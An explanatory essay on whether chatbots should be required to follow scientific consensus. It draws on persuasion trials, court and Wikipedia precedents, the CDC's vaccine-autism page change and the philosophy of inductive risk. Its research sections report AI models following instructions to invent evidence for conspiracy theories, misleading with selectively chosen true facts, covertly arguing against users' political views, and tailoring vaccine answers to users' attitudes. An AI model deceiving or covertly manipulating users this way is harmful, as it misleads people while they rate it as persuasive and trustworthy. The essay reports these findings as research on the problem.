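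Chatbots may be no better than official health material at changing people's minds about vaccines. Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer. A three-minute conversation with a chatbot raised their intention to vaccinate their child by 7 to 10 points out of 100, compared with no message. But official health material worked at least as well, and its effect lasted through a 15-day follow-up, while the chatbots' effect faded.

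Web search is another fair comparison, since many people would use it if they had no chatbot. In British trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots and web search increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones to the same extent. Climate change was one of the four subjects tested, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The result counts against some critics' fear that chatbots would leave people worse informed, but the chatbots created no more common ground than a search engine did.

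### Evidence or authority?

The choice between an assertion rule and an evidence rule depends partly on whether people are persuaded by the AI system's word or by its reasons. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came close to comparing the two by changing one feature of the original conversations at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose initial belief in their chosen conspiracy theory averaged about 82 out of 100.

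| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. The groups were too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points between versions, so the order of the other five means little. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single tailored message, and 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic.

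The version without evidence matters most for choosing between rules, because the AI still told people that their theory was false. It supported this claim with stories and appeals to feeling, and was about a third as effective as the original method. This suggests that a chatbot that follows an assertion rule and says "no, vaccines do not cause autism" will persuade few doubters unless it also explains how researchers know.

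The experiment does not show that appeals to consensus are useless, because the AI in the version without evidence also hardly ever mentioned experts. Costello and colleagues analysed what the AI said in four of the versions and found that belief fell further where the AI made more use of facts and rebuttals, and also where it cited more sources and expert agreement. The association with facts and rebuttals was somewhat stronger, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI also chose when to cite experts, and may have done so most where the evidence was strongest. A direct test would assign people to an AI that cites only the consensus, one that gives only the evidence, or one that does both.

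In three pooled experiments with 2,594 people, the conversations reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, but they still reduced it by about 11 points among people whose trust in AI was well below average.

Who reads an answer may matter more than how it is written. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (PLOS Climate, September 2026), Wang had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the claims and the answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, with higher ratings from those who already accepted the scientific consensus, younger people, and those who knew ChatGPT well. Signs of authority in an answer were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes, while a positive tone and richer content were associated with higher credibility. These are correlations, but they fit the finding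 that content has more effect than authority. They also suggest that chatbots are most believable to people who have the least need of persuasion.

### The same method in reverse

If evidence persuades people, false evidence may too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and told AI systems to argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

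In the experiments where GPT-4o was free to lie, people also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory, and said it told them more that they had not heard before. Developers who judge their products by user ratings would therefore have no warning that the AI was misleading people.

More encouragingly, after a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments also cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while leaving it about as good at arguing against conspiracy theories. In some conversations, it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

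The rest of the time, it often misled people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A prohibition rule that checked each sentence against the consensus would miss this, along with much of what critics object to in Grokipedia. The instruction that worked was closer to an evidence rule and did not mention consensus.

Models from different developers vary widely in how readily they follow instructions to mislead. When the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. This suggests that developers can build a very capable model that resists such instructions, but most had not done so.

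### Open and covert persuasion

Ordinary chatbots are not meant to persuade people, but experiments show how much influence they could have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100, the debaters by 8 and the canvassers by 7. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win £1,000.

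The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's judgments of whether a persuader had lied had almost no relationship to whether its claims were false. Users therefore cannot reliably filter out errors, which is a strong argument for holding developers to some standard of accuracy. These findings also give less reason to hope that a true consensus will persuade people simply because it is true.

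When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to give anyone a lasting belief about policy, so people would have to keep consulting chatbots to maintain a shared baseline.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally, though most people do not ask about politics very often. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it. The covert persuasion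 moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert version failed partly because conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of them, and four in ten people never saw the subject mentioned. The rest usually saw a couple of sentences about it in a reply about something else. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

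This result is reassuring about developers who secretly want to steer their users, but less encouraging for a consensus rule, which would also work through brief statements, and only when a question touched on the science. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines, however, has raised the subject and wants an answer. That is closer to the open conversation, so the effect of a rule probably lies somewhere between the two results.

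### Would doubters go elsewhere?

Answers that annoy people can still persuade them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that climate sceptics in an early study of GPT-3 were disappointed with the conversation but came away more supportive of the scientific consensus. However, these sceptics had signed up for a study, and at home they could have closed the window and tried another chatbot.

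In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them were slightly more likely to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't trust it less or send fewer messages. But the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so the number of messages is weak evidence of who would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

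Telling people that a chatbot is biased can make it less persuasive. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison (2026) had Americans discuss economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Those who first read a short message saying that it was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than those who read a neutral message. A politician who disliked a chatbot's answers on climate change could make the same accusation without refuting any of them, and it would be easier to believe if a law dictated the answers.

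Democrats and Republicans may already respond differently to a chatbot because of its brand. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans fact-checks written by Grok or by Perplexity, an AI search engine. When participants knew which system had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. If this is typical, two chatbots could give the same correct answer about vaccines, with one convincing only Democrats and the other only Republicans.

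How much this matters depends on how many doubters switch to another chatbot. Suppose a cautious answer lowers a doubter's belief in a false claim by 6 points, and a firmer answer, required by a rule, lowers it by 12. Suppose also that a chatbot tuned to the doubter's politics raises it by 12, about as much as GPT-4o did when it argued for conspiracy theories. If more than one in four doubters switch to that chatbot because of the rule, doubters will on average be more wrong than if they had all received the cautious answer, and the rule will also have divided them from everyone else.

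These numbers are only an illustration. None of the experiments described here let people choose between chatbots with different politics, so the results cannot show how many would switch. A useful study would follow the same people for months and record where they went after an answer they disliked. Until there is good evidence on this, the results from *Just the Facts* favour a gentle approach. The AI that only tried to inform people changed their minds about as much as the one that tried to persuade them, and it gave them less reason to feel that someone was trying to influence them.

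## Who would decide what the consensus is?

Any rule about scientific consensus needs somebody to decide what the consensus is, and nobody yet has that job for AI systems. Judges, Wikipedia's editors and social media companies have had to make similar decisions, with mixed results.

### Judges

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a jury could not hear evidence from an early lie detector. James Frye, who was on trial for murder, had passed a test based on his blood pressure, and his lawyers wanted the psychologist who gave it to testify. The court said the test had not gained "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists. Over the following decades, most American courts adopted general acceptance as their standard for new scientific evidence.

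Under the *Frye* test, judges decided whether to admit scientific testimony based on whether the relevant experts accepted the science, rather than assessing it themselves. But the result depended on which experts counted as relevant. From the 1970s, courts let forensic dentists identify attackers from bite marks because other forensic dentists accepted the method. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies found no scientific basis for claims to identify one person this way. The test could also exclude sound research just because it was new.

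The Supreme Court abandoned the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The case concerned two boys with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The lower courts had refused to consider their evidence.

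The Supreme Court held that the rules of evidence Congress enacted in 1975, which do not mention general acceptance, had replaced the *Frye* test. It told judges to ask whether an expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and whether scientists generally accept it. Agreement among scientists became one piece of evidence among several, as it is under an evidence rule. The families still lost, because an appeals court excluded their experts again in 1995 under the new test.

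Chief Justice William Rehnquist worried that the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Later evidence supported his concern. In a survey of 400 state judges that Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published in 2001, only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, an idea the Court had told judges to use. Courts also continued to admit bite-mark evidence. New York, Illinois and several other states have kept the older *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field.

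Judges did well on vaccines and autism, though. More than 5,000 families brought claims under the compensation programme that Congress created in 1986, and the court's "special masters" heard a few test cases for all of them. They considered the questions about reliability that the Supreme Court had listed in *Daubert*. They rejected the first three cases in February 2009, 20 months after the first hearing began, and three more in 2010. Both sides had called experts and cross-examined each other's, and the special masters explained their reasons at length. This is a good way to settle one important claim, but it is far too slow for the range of questions people ask chatbots.

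### Volunteer editors

Wikipedia's editors work much faster, under public rules. They must give each view *due weight*, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, so a view that hardly any expert holds may get no mention in a general article. If a fringe theory has its own article, the editors must explain how experts regard it. For medical claims, they should rely on systematic reviews, textbooks and statements by national or international expert bodies, and generally avoid single studies.

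Another of Wikipedia's rules would suit AI systems well. An editor who writes that most scientists hold a view must cite a source that says so directly, and may not infer it from a collection of individual papers. This prevents an enthusiast from claiming a consensus based on whatever a search turns up.

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), by the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, examines how these rules worked in practice. In Wikipedia's early years, many English articles on fringe subjects gave false balance. They later became much blunter about what the evidence showed, although the written policy on neutrality had changed little. Editors who favoured mainstream sources won arguments over what the policy meant, and many of their opponents gave up or were banned. The articles improved partly because the people who objected had left. Some readers who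 think Wikipedia is biased may now prefer Grokipedia.

Croatian Wikipedia shows that volunteer editing can fail badly. For about a decade, a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the site and blocked editors who disagreed with them. Articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime government, among other distortions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published a report on the takeover in 2021, after other volunteers had removed the group's leader. The Croatian edition's written principles were much the same as the English edition's, but it lacked a large number of editors with different views.

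### Platforms that followed the health authorities

In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, said the company would remove anything that went against World Health Organization recommendations on COVID-19. That October, YouTube banned claims about COVID vaccines that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities. In September 2021 it extended the ban to claims about other approved vaccines, including the claim that they cause autism.

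By following health authorities, YouTube gave its moderators a published position to apply and avoided judging the medicine itself. But it also adopted the authorities' mistakes. In April 2020 the WHO was still denying that the virus was airborne, so on a strict reading, a physicist who correctly explained how it spread would have broken YouTube's rule.

YouTube later loosened its policy. It merged its medical rules into a simpler set in August 2023 and dropped the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that people YouTube had banned under the retired rules could apply to return. Alphabet cited its commitment to free expression and complained that Biden administration officials had pressed it to remove videos that did not break its rules.

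Facebook reversed its policy faster. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, it began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. On 26 May it stopped, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had written in the journal *Science* that both a natural origin and a laboratory accident remained possible, and President Biden ordered a new intelligence review on the day Facebook changed its policy. In emails that the Judiciary Committee published in 2023, a senior executive asked why Facebook had removed the claim, and a colleague replied that "we shouldn't have done it" and blamed pressure from the administration and others.

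The claim Facebook banned may well be false. Most American intelligence agencies judged in August 2021 that nobody had genetically engineered the virus, although a natural virus could still have escaped from a laboratory. In 2025 a WHO expert group said the evidence favoured a natural origin but did not rule out a laboratory accident. Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as settled. A rule based on consensus in the strict sense would not have applied to the subject, but Facebook asked health authorities which claims were false, and they had no procedure for reporting that scientists had not yet agreed.

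### When an official position leaves the consensus

YouTube's arrangement assumed that the WHO and local health authorities would agree on vaccine safety. In the United States, they stopped agreeing in November 2025, when the CDC began to describe "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim not based on evidence.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. KFF Health News reported that nobody had asked the CDC's own developmental disability group for its views. On the page, the CDC justified the new wording by arguing that its earlier statement had broken the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of what they publish. A spokesman for Kennedy's department told CBS News that the change was a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science".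 The American Academy of Pediatrics called on the CDC to stop amplifying false claims, according to Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025).

In July 2026, the CDC removed the footnote about its agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy while seeking his support for its nominee for director. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that a new note says scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and that the rest of the page is unchanged. Cassidy backed the nominee but still called the page wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, said the new note was also false, because researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic.

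The page also cites the 2010 paper linking the hepatitis B vaccine to autism. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the publisher retracted the paper in May 2026 after an independent statistician found "fundamental methodological flaws". Government reviewers had already judged it insufficient in 2014. The CDC left the citation in place when it edited the page two months after the retraction.

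By early March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C. had announced that they would no longer fully follow the CDC's new childhood vaccine schedule, according to KFF, a health research organisation. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and that some are writing their own guidance. American parents may now have to choose between several official positions.

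A similar dispute over climate science took a different course. On 29 July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a review of how greenhouse gases affect the American climate. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, all known for criticising mainstream climate science or its use in policy. One was Ross McKitrick, who had proposed the carbon tax linked to temperature. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed and that cutting emissions too aggressively could do more harm than good. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their work in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

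The National Academies had started a self-funded review by early August instead of waiting for a government request. On 17 September their committee reported that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. It called the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". Robert Kopp and Andrew Dessler, the climate scientist who had questioned Grok, organised more than 85 researchers to write a reply of over 400 pages. They argued that the five authors had used evidence selectively and misrepresented studies.

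Wright disbanded the group in September 2025, after two environmental organisations sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. The EPA repealed its finding anyway in February, but it based the repeal on legal arguments about its powers and said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court within a week.

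The Energy Department published its report under the authors' names and invited comments, so critics knew whose claims they were answering. The CDC replaced its old statement at the same web address and named no author, so readers and search tools that already relied on the page found the new claim there. In both cases, an independent body restated the mainstream view within two months. An AI system that relied on one government source would have repeated a claim that most specialists reject, but one that compared several sources would at least have found the conflict.

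### What chatbots say about vaccines since the change

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing chatbots' answers before and after the CDC changed its page. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which came out ten months after the change, reports 5,400 answers about vaccine safety. Another model scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (in line with the consensus). DeepSeek's answers to moderately sceptical users averaged 8.67. Users' attitudes were placed on a five-level scale, and DeepSeek's score rose by 0.24 with each step towards accepting the evidence, or about one point across the whole scale. Grok never refused to answer, but it adapted its answers to the user.

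*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) comes closest to testing the page's influence. It presented models with false claims backed by 16 combinations of authority and evidence. One claim was that preservatives in childhood vaccines cause autism by disrupting brain development. GPT-4o largely resisted such claims and shifted mildly only when both the authority and the evidence were strong. Llama was more susceptible than the other models when the claim was framed as anti-establishment.

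The CDC's page has a government agency's authority and a list of citations, so it might have more effect than an anonymous blog post, especially on a chatbot that retrieves it from the web. Researchers could easily test the page's effect directly by giving the same model the old page, the new page or the WHO's 2025 review, asking whether vaccines cause autism, and measuring how much the answer changed.

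### The argument from capture

The CDC case illustrates a danger that *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) described four years earlier. The paper argued that AI systems should have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Somebody would have to judge which statements those were, and the paper warned that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda.

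"Truthful AI" proposed two kinds of institution. Certifiers would examine a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on particular statements that someone had challenged. A captured certifier could insist on "brainwashed" systems, while a captured adjudicator could censor individual claims.

The damage could also outlast the government that caused it. Suppose a government appoints sympathetic adjudicators, who wrongly rule that a contested claim is true. Later adjudicators may treat the ruling as precedent, or consult AI systems that were certified because they agreed with it. Evans and colleagues also feared that limits on what AI systems say could spread to what people say, for example if everyone came to rely on a certified assistant to vouch for their statements.

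The CDC's use of the Data Quality Act makes this argument stronger than it was in 2021. Congress passed the act to keep official information accurate, but officials used it to remove an accurate statement. Officials could use the "truth-seeking" condition in the federal purchasing order the same way, or any consensus rule that a federal agency administers.

The experiments on persuasion suggest that a bare verdict from a chatbot changes few minds, so a captured body would gain more power over belief by controlling which evidence the system could cite than by dictating its verdicts. But many people are undecided and could be influenced. In April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, and fewer than 5% thought it definitely true. Most called it "probably true" or "probably false", according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the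 Public's Uncertainty*.

The usual reply is that someone still decides how a chatbot answers even if no standard is required, and at present a few companies do. They can change the answer overnight, as xAI did with Grok, and nobody outside the company has a say. Evans and colleagues similarly expect some rules about AI falsehoods to develop in any case, and think that careful planning is more likely to produce good ones than a rushed response to a scandal.

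This is a good reason to want outside scrutiny of the companies, but a weaker reason to give one public body the final say. Companies also give in to government pressure, as the Facebook emails suggest, but they do not all do so at once, and a user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. If every chatbot had to follow the same captured body, they would all repeat its errors, and comparing them would no longer help.

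### Asking the scientists directly

One way around a captured agency is to survey scientists directly. Peter Vickers's international network attempts this, and the University of Chicago's Clark Center has done it with economists for more than a decade. The centre regularly asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, from 1 to 10, and publishes every answer under the economist's name. This makes the result harder to misreport, but the organisers choose the panel and the questions, and the American panel comes almost entirely from a few elite universities.

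Surveys are especially useful for showing that there is no consensus. In a survey that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, 168 experts from 47 countries gave an average probability of 77% that COVID-19 had a natural origin and 21% that it came from a research accident. If Facebook had seen figures like these in February 2021, it would have had little reason to treat the question as closed. The main drawback of surveys is that writing a fair question, finding the right specialists and persuading them to reply can take months, so they suit a list of a few hundred lasting claims better than a breaking story.

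### Consensus meters

Software can produce an answer in seconds. Consensus, a search engine for research papers, has a coloured bar called the Consensus Meter that shows how many of the papers it found answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no" to a question. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes tests of the search engine in September 2025. It did well in some respects. The tester found no invented references, and the search engine recognised a question based on a famous hoax.

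The meter was much less reliable. When the tester asked whether ivermectin, a drug for parasites, can treat cancer, the meter leaned towards yes, although the written summary said there was not enough evidence in humans. It was also misleading about whether fentanyl passes quickly through the skin on contact, and about the supposed benefits of ear seeds, which are stuck to the ears as a form of acupuncture. The search engine's free mode summarises at most ten papers from their abstracts, and the meter seems to count weak studies as much as strong ones. The McGill Office for Science and Society compares this to giving a new influencer's film review the same weight as an experienced critic's.

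The wording of the question mattered too. The search engine gave a favourable answer when asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a therapy that uses suction on the skin. When asked about the "scientific consensus" on cupping, it found different papers and reported a lack of good evidence. Three identical questions about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy also produced noticeably different answers. Only one mentioned that the illness being treated might explain the apparent risk.

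Newer software may fix the inconsistency, but two problems would remain. Scientists rarely publish papers refuting treatments they consider absurd, so most of the literature on those treatments comes from people who believe in them. And anyone who knows that a machine is counting papers has a reason to produce more, which AI has made much easier. A better meter would weigh studies by quality and drop retracted ones, but someone would have to choose the weights, and Kennedy's department would choose different ones from the WHO. Models also can't yet judge evidence reliably, as the UNESCO and UCL tests showed.

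### Several bodies instead of one

Evans and colleagues suggest having more than one body judge what is true, so that no single actor can control the result. They admit that this also increases the chance of at least one body being captured. How much the arrangement helps depends on how the bodies' answers are combined.

Suppose five bodies each have a 10% chance of capture over some period, independently of one another. The captured ones all push for the same false claim, and the rest judge correctly.

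| Who has to agree before a claim counts as consensus | Chance that captured bodies can block a true claim | Chance that they can approve a false one |
|---|---|---|
| A single body | 10% | 10% |
| All five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least four of the five | 8% | 0.05% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all five to agree gives each of them a veto, so one captured agency could remove vaccine safety from the consensus. Requiring four makes it very hard to approve a falsehood and prevents one rogue body from blocking the rest. The figures depend heavily on the bodies being independent. If the same government appoints or funds all five, it may capture them together, and the real risk is close to that of a single body. A sensible group would therefore include foreign and international institutions and professional societies as well as national academies. Even then, the bodies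 would share much of their evidence, so requiring them to agree would protect better against political interference than against an honest mistake like the one about ulcers.

*Truthful AI* also suggests using decentralised systems such as Wikipedia, which are harder to capture because many scattered people run them. The English Wikipedia supports this, but the Croatian edition shows that resistance to capture depends on how many people take part and how varied they are. A third idea is for a government to set the overall standard and license competing private regulators to enforce it. Competition might keep costs down, but developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient regulator.

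### Sources and appeals

A chatbot that reports a consensus can also name the bodies behind it and date each of their statements. In November 2025, for example, the CDC changed its position on vaccines and autism, but the WHO and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed and kept theirs. Telling a parent this is much more informative than saying that "health authorities" consider the question open. The system should also check for retractions and use dated copies of its sources, since an agency can rewrite a page without changing its web address.

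People also need a way to challenge a ruling. One example is the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Facebook's owner, Meta, funds but does not control. In July 2022 Meta asked the board whether it should keep removing COVID-19 misinformation, by then defined by a list of about 80 banned claims. In April 2023 the board advised Meta to reassess each claim, consult a wider range of experts and disclose government requests to remove content. The advice was sensible, but it came nearly two years after Facebook had stopped banning the claim that the virus was man-made. An appeals process for AI systems would need to reach decisions within weeks.

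Evans and colleagues add that rulings should rest on outside evidence rather than precedent, so that new findings can overturn them. The 239 scientists who supported the letter on airborne spread in 2020 could then have appealed, with a right to a reasoned answer. Campaigners would appeal too, and the tobacco industry showed how long a well-funded group can keep a settled question in dispute. The appeal body could limit this by rehearing a claim only if someone brought evidence it had not considered.

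The last safeguard Evans and colleagues propose is to let AI systems disagree with the ruling as long as they say so. A system could tell the user that the adjudicators would probably consider its next statement false, then make the statement and give its reasons. In early 2020, a chatbot working this way could have questioned the WHO's denial of airborne spread. A rule prohibiting disagreement would have prevented this. Evans and colleagues see it as a sign that a truth standard is going wrong if it bans a system from expressing an opinion even with careful qualifications.

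## Where should the requirement stop?

Suppose a panel declares a drug safe and every chatbot has to repeat its verdict. That verdict is partly a value judgement, because "safe" means the remaining risk is small enough to accept. A consensus rule can therefore spread value judgements even when the panel is honest, well run and independent.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Most people would want to be much surer that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call this the *argument from inductive risk*, where inductive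 risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

A company deciding whether to release a batch could calculate its threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the batch is bad, H the harm from releasing a bad batch and W the harm from withholding a good one. The expected harm is *p*H if the company releases the batch and (1 − *p*)W if it does not. Releasing it is better when

*p* < W ÷ (H + W).

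| Batch | H | W | Release if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt buckles | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| A headache pill | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The only treatment for a fatal disease | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |

If tests put *p* at 1% for all three, the company should ship the buckles and the treatment for the fatal disease but hold back the headache pill. Chemists can estimate *p*, but they can't use chemistry to decide how to value H and W.

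Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. A pathologist reread the liver slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three readings differed, and the seven pathologists disagreed enough that they resorted to majority votes.

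A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as a tumour tends to overstate the danger, which may burden industry with needless rules, while one who counts none tends to understate it, which may expose the public to harm. The toxicologists also had to decide whether dioxin had a safe dose. The study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

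Douglas does not think that wanting a claim to be true is a reason to believe it, and she accepts that values matter little when there is almost no chance of being wrong. A claim with a one-in-a-million chance of error passes even the threshold for the headache pill. A consensus rule is therefore easiest to justify for claims that pass any sensible threshold, such as the claim that humans are warming the planet. If the rule also covered bare verdicts of "safe" on borderline risks, every chatbot would repeat one panel's view of how much risk is acceptable.

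### Giving everyone the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. The evidence that it contains no live virus could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict suits both. Scientists should instead give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide what to do. This approach works well for a chatbot because a wrong answer could do much more harm to some users than to others.

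Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting that *p* is 1% means accepting that hypothesis, so the scientist must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without probabilities.

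Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Steele sides with Rudner in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, partly because of how advisers have to report. For example, an adviser with only a vague sense of the risk who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" has to decide which mistake would be worse. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Wendy Parker thinks a related argument exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty in climate prediction.

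*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position that seems right. It argues that Jeffrey's approach can work where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the probabilities. The dioxin study fails the first condition because any probability calculated from it depends on how someone read the slides. A chatbot that reported such a probability should also say what choices went into it.

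### The IPCC's two scales

The closest thing to Jeffrey's proposal in everyday use is the IPCC's system for its authors. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. One of them, the *likelihood* scale, matches seven terms to probabilities, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100%), and authors can add other terms. The last three examples below come from the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy*.

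| Term | Probability | Example from the latest IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 1.5°C |
| Likely | 66–100% | Human activity has increased rain and snow over land since 1950 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | By 2100, land and oceans will release more carbon than they absorb |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Hot extremes of the past decade would have occurred without human influence |

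The *confidence* scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", which are not probabilities. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is ("limited", "medium" or "robust") and how far experts agree ("low", "medium" or "high"). Expert agreement is thus one consideration alongside the evidence, as it is under an evidence rule.

The IPCC often uses the two scales together. Dethier (2023) gives an example from the fifth report, where the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. "Likely" gives the probability, and "high confidence" indicates how far to trust it. Using both is a practical answer to Rudner's point that a probability is itself a hypothesis. Where the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC authors may drop the qualifiers and state a fact, so no one has to say that humans are "very likely" warming the planet.

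The philosopher Gregor Betz has cited the IPCC to show that scientists can keep moral and political values out of their findings. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes this, and the IPCC's guidance gives the objection some support. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors that they could word a finding to minimise either false alarms or missed dangers, and that this choice would affect which information they emphasised. Writers for the R Street Institute add that decision-makers need to know the consequences of an outcome as well as its likelihood. The two scales make value judgements smaller and easier to see but do not eliminate them.

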